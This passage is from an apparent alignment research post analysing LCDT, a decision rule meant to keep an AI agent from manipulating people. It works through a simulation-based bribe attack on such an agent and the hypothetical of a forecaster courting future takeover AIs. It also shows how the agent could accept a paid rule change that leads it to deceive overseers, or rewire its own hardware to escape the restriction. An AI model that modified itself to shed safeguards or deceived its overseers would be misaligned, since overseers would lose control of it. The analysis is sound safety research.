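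LCDT's cuts don't block the bribe, because a simple program pays the reward. The adversary is an agent, but it set up the simulation before the copies chose, so their choices don't affect its decisions. If the adversary read each answer before deciding whether to pay, LCDT would cut the link and the bribe would fail.

How well the attack works depends on the agent's beliefs about which of several identical-looking situations it is in, which Treutlein calls its anthropic beliefs. Suppose action X earns 1 in a simulation and 0 in reality, and action Y earns the reverse. The agent puts probability π on somebody having run the thousand copies.

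Suppose the simulation story has probability π. Under a rule that gives each copy full weight, such as generalised thirding, the odds that the agent is a copy are 1,000π to 1, so it chooses X once π is above 0.001. Under a rule that keeps the story's probability at π and divides it among everyone in the story, the agent's chance of being a copy is slightly less than π, so it chooses X only if π is above about one half. Under the first rule, the adversary may not need to run the simulation, as long as the agent thinks there is a one in five hundred chance that the adversary did.

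Treutlein asked whether short-sightedness was supposed to cover cases like this, since the agent acts for the sake of things that happen at other times and places. An agent that only wants to match HCH may be harder to bribe, because HCH's answer to a question is the same inside a simulation as outside. That assumes the agent's goal refers to HCH itself and not to the signal that indicates a match, since an adversary can fake the signal.

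In the forecasting proposal, Arun suggests a similar possibility, that a forecaster might give answers designed to earn rewards from AIs that will later take over, even on questions that resolve before the takeover. Such answers would score badly in ordinary training, which might remove the habit, but Arun allows that the pressure might be too weak.

### Whether the agent would keep using LCDT

The obvious remedy for an agent that keeps losing money is to change how it makes decisions. Byrnes thought a good causal reasoner would at least notice the missing links.

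Hubinger replied that the agent knows about the links and doesn't care. He added that anyone who thinks the agent will abandon LCDT has to name a situation in which LCDT recommends doing so. He thought there was none, because an LCDT agent can't believe, while it is choosing, that changing itself will achieve anything. He concluded that an agent shouldn't stop using LCDT once it starts.

An agent that has accepted the contract 65 times has all 65 losses in its world model, which also correctly predicts that a CDT agent would have declined. If someone now offers to turn it into a CDT agent for free, it sees no benefit, because the change would help only by altering its next decision, and it treats that decision as fixed. Hubinger is right that noticing the missing links gives the agent no reason to restore them. Cutting those links keeps the agent using LCDT, but it also prevents the agent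 from fixing the fault that loses it money.

CDT agents can repair some of their faults. A CDT agent that hears about the two boxes before the seller makes her prediction can rewrite itself to refuse them, which saves it $0.25. An LCDT agent does not rewrite itself, and it buys a box.

Hubinger's conclusion is too strong in one respect, though. An LCDT agent sees neither benefit nor harm in changing itself, so it has no motive to stop using LCDT, but anyone with access to the agent and something it wants can buy the change for almost nothing. If the stranger offers 0.01 for permission to install a different decision rule, the agent accepts. It would accept the same 0.01 for a rule that made it deceive its overseers, as long as the harm came only through its later decisions. A CDT agent would at least consider whether the new rule served its goals.

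As one commenter feared, the agent could also get round the restriction on its own by changing the logic gates in its processor. To prevent this, the agent's model has to represent the gates as parts of an agent.

If the model fails to do that, the agent regains control over its later self. Suppose it gives itself an even chance of finishing a factory worth 10. Rewiring the gates to guarantee that it finishes is worth 5, so it will rewire them if doing so loses it less than 5 in value. It could also plan the five-day job properly, since it would see that the later days' work depends on the first.

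An LCDT agent that can modify itself wouldn't regain a reason to deceive people, provided that they were still labelled as agents. A plan to mislead an overseer has to work through the overseer's decision, and LCDT cuts the link from the agent's decision to the overseer's whether or not the agent can rewire itself. In iterated imitation, for example, failing the early rounds helps the agent only because of what the human does in the last one. The remaining risk is that the agent removes its own restrictions by accident. If the easiest way to ensure the factory gets finished is to install an ordinary CDT planner, the agent will install one, and that planner will take its influence on people into account.
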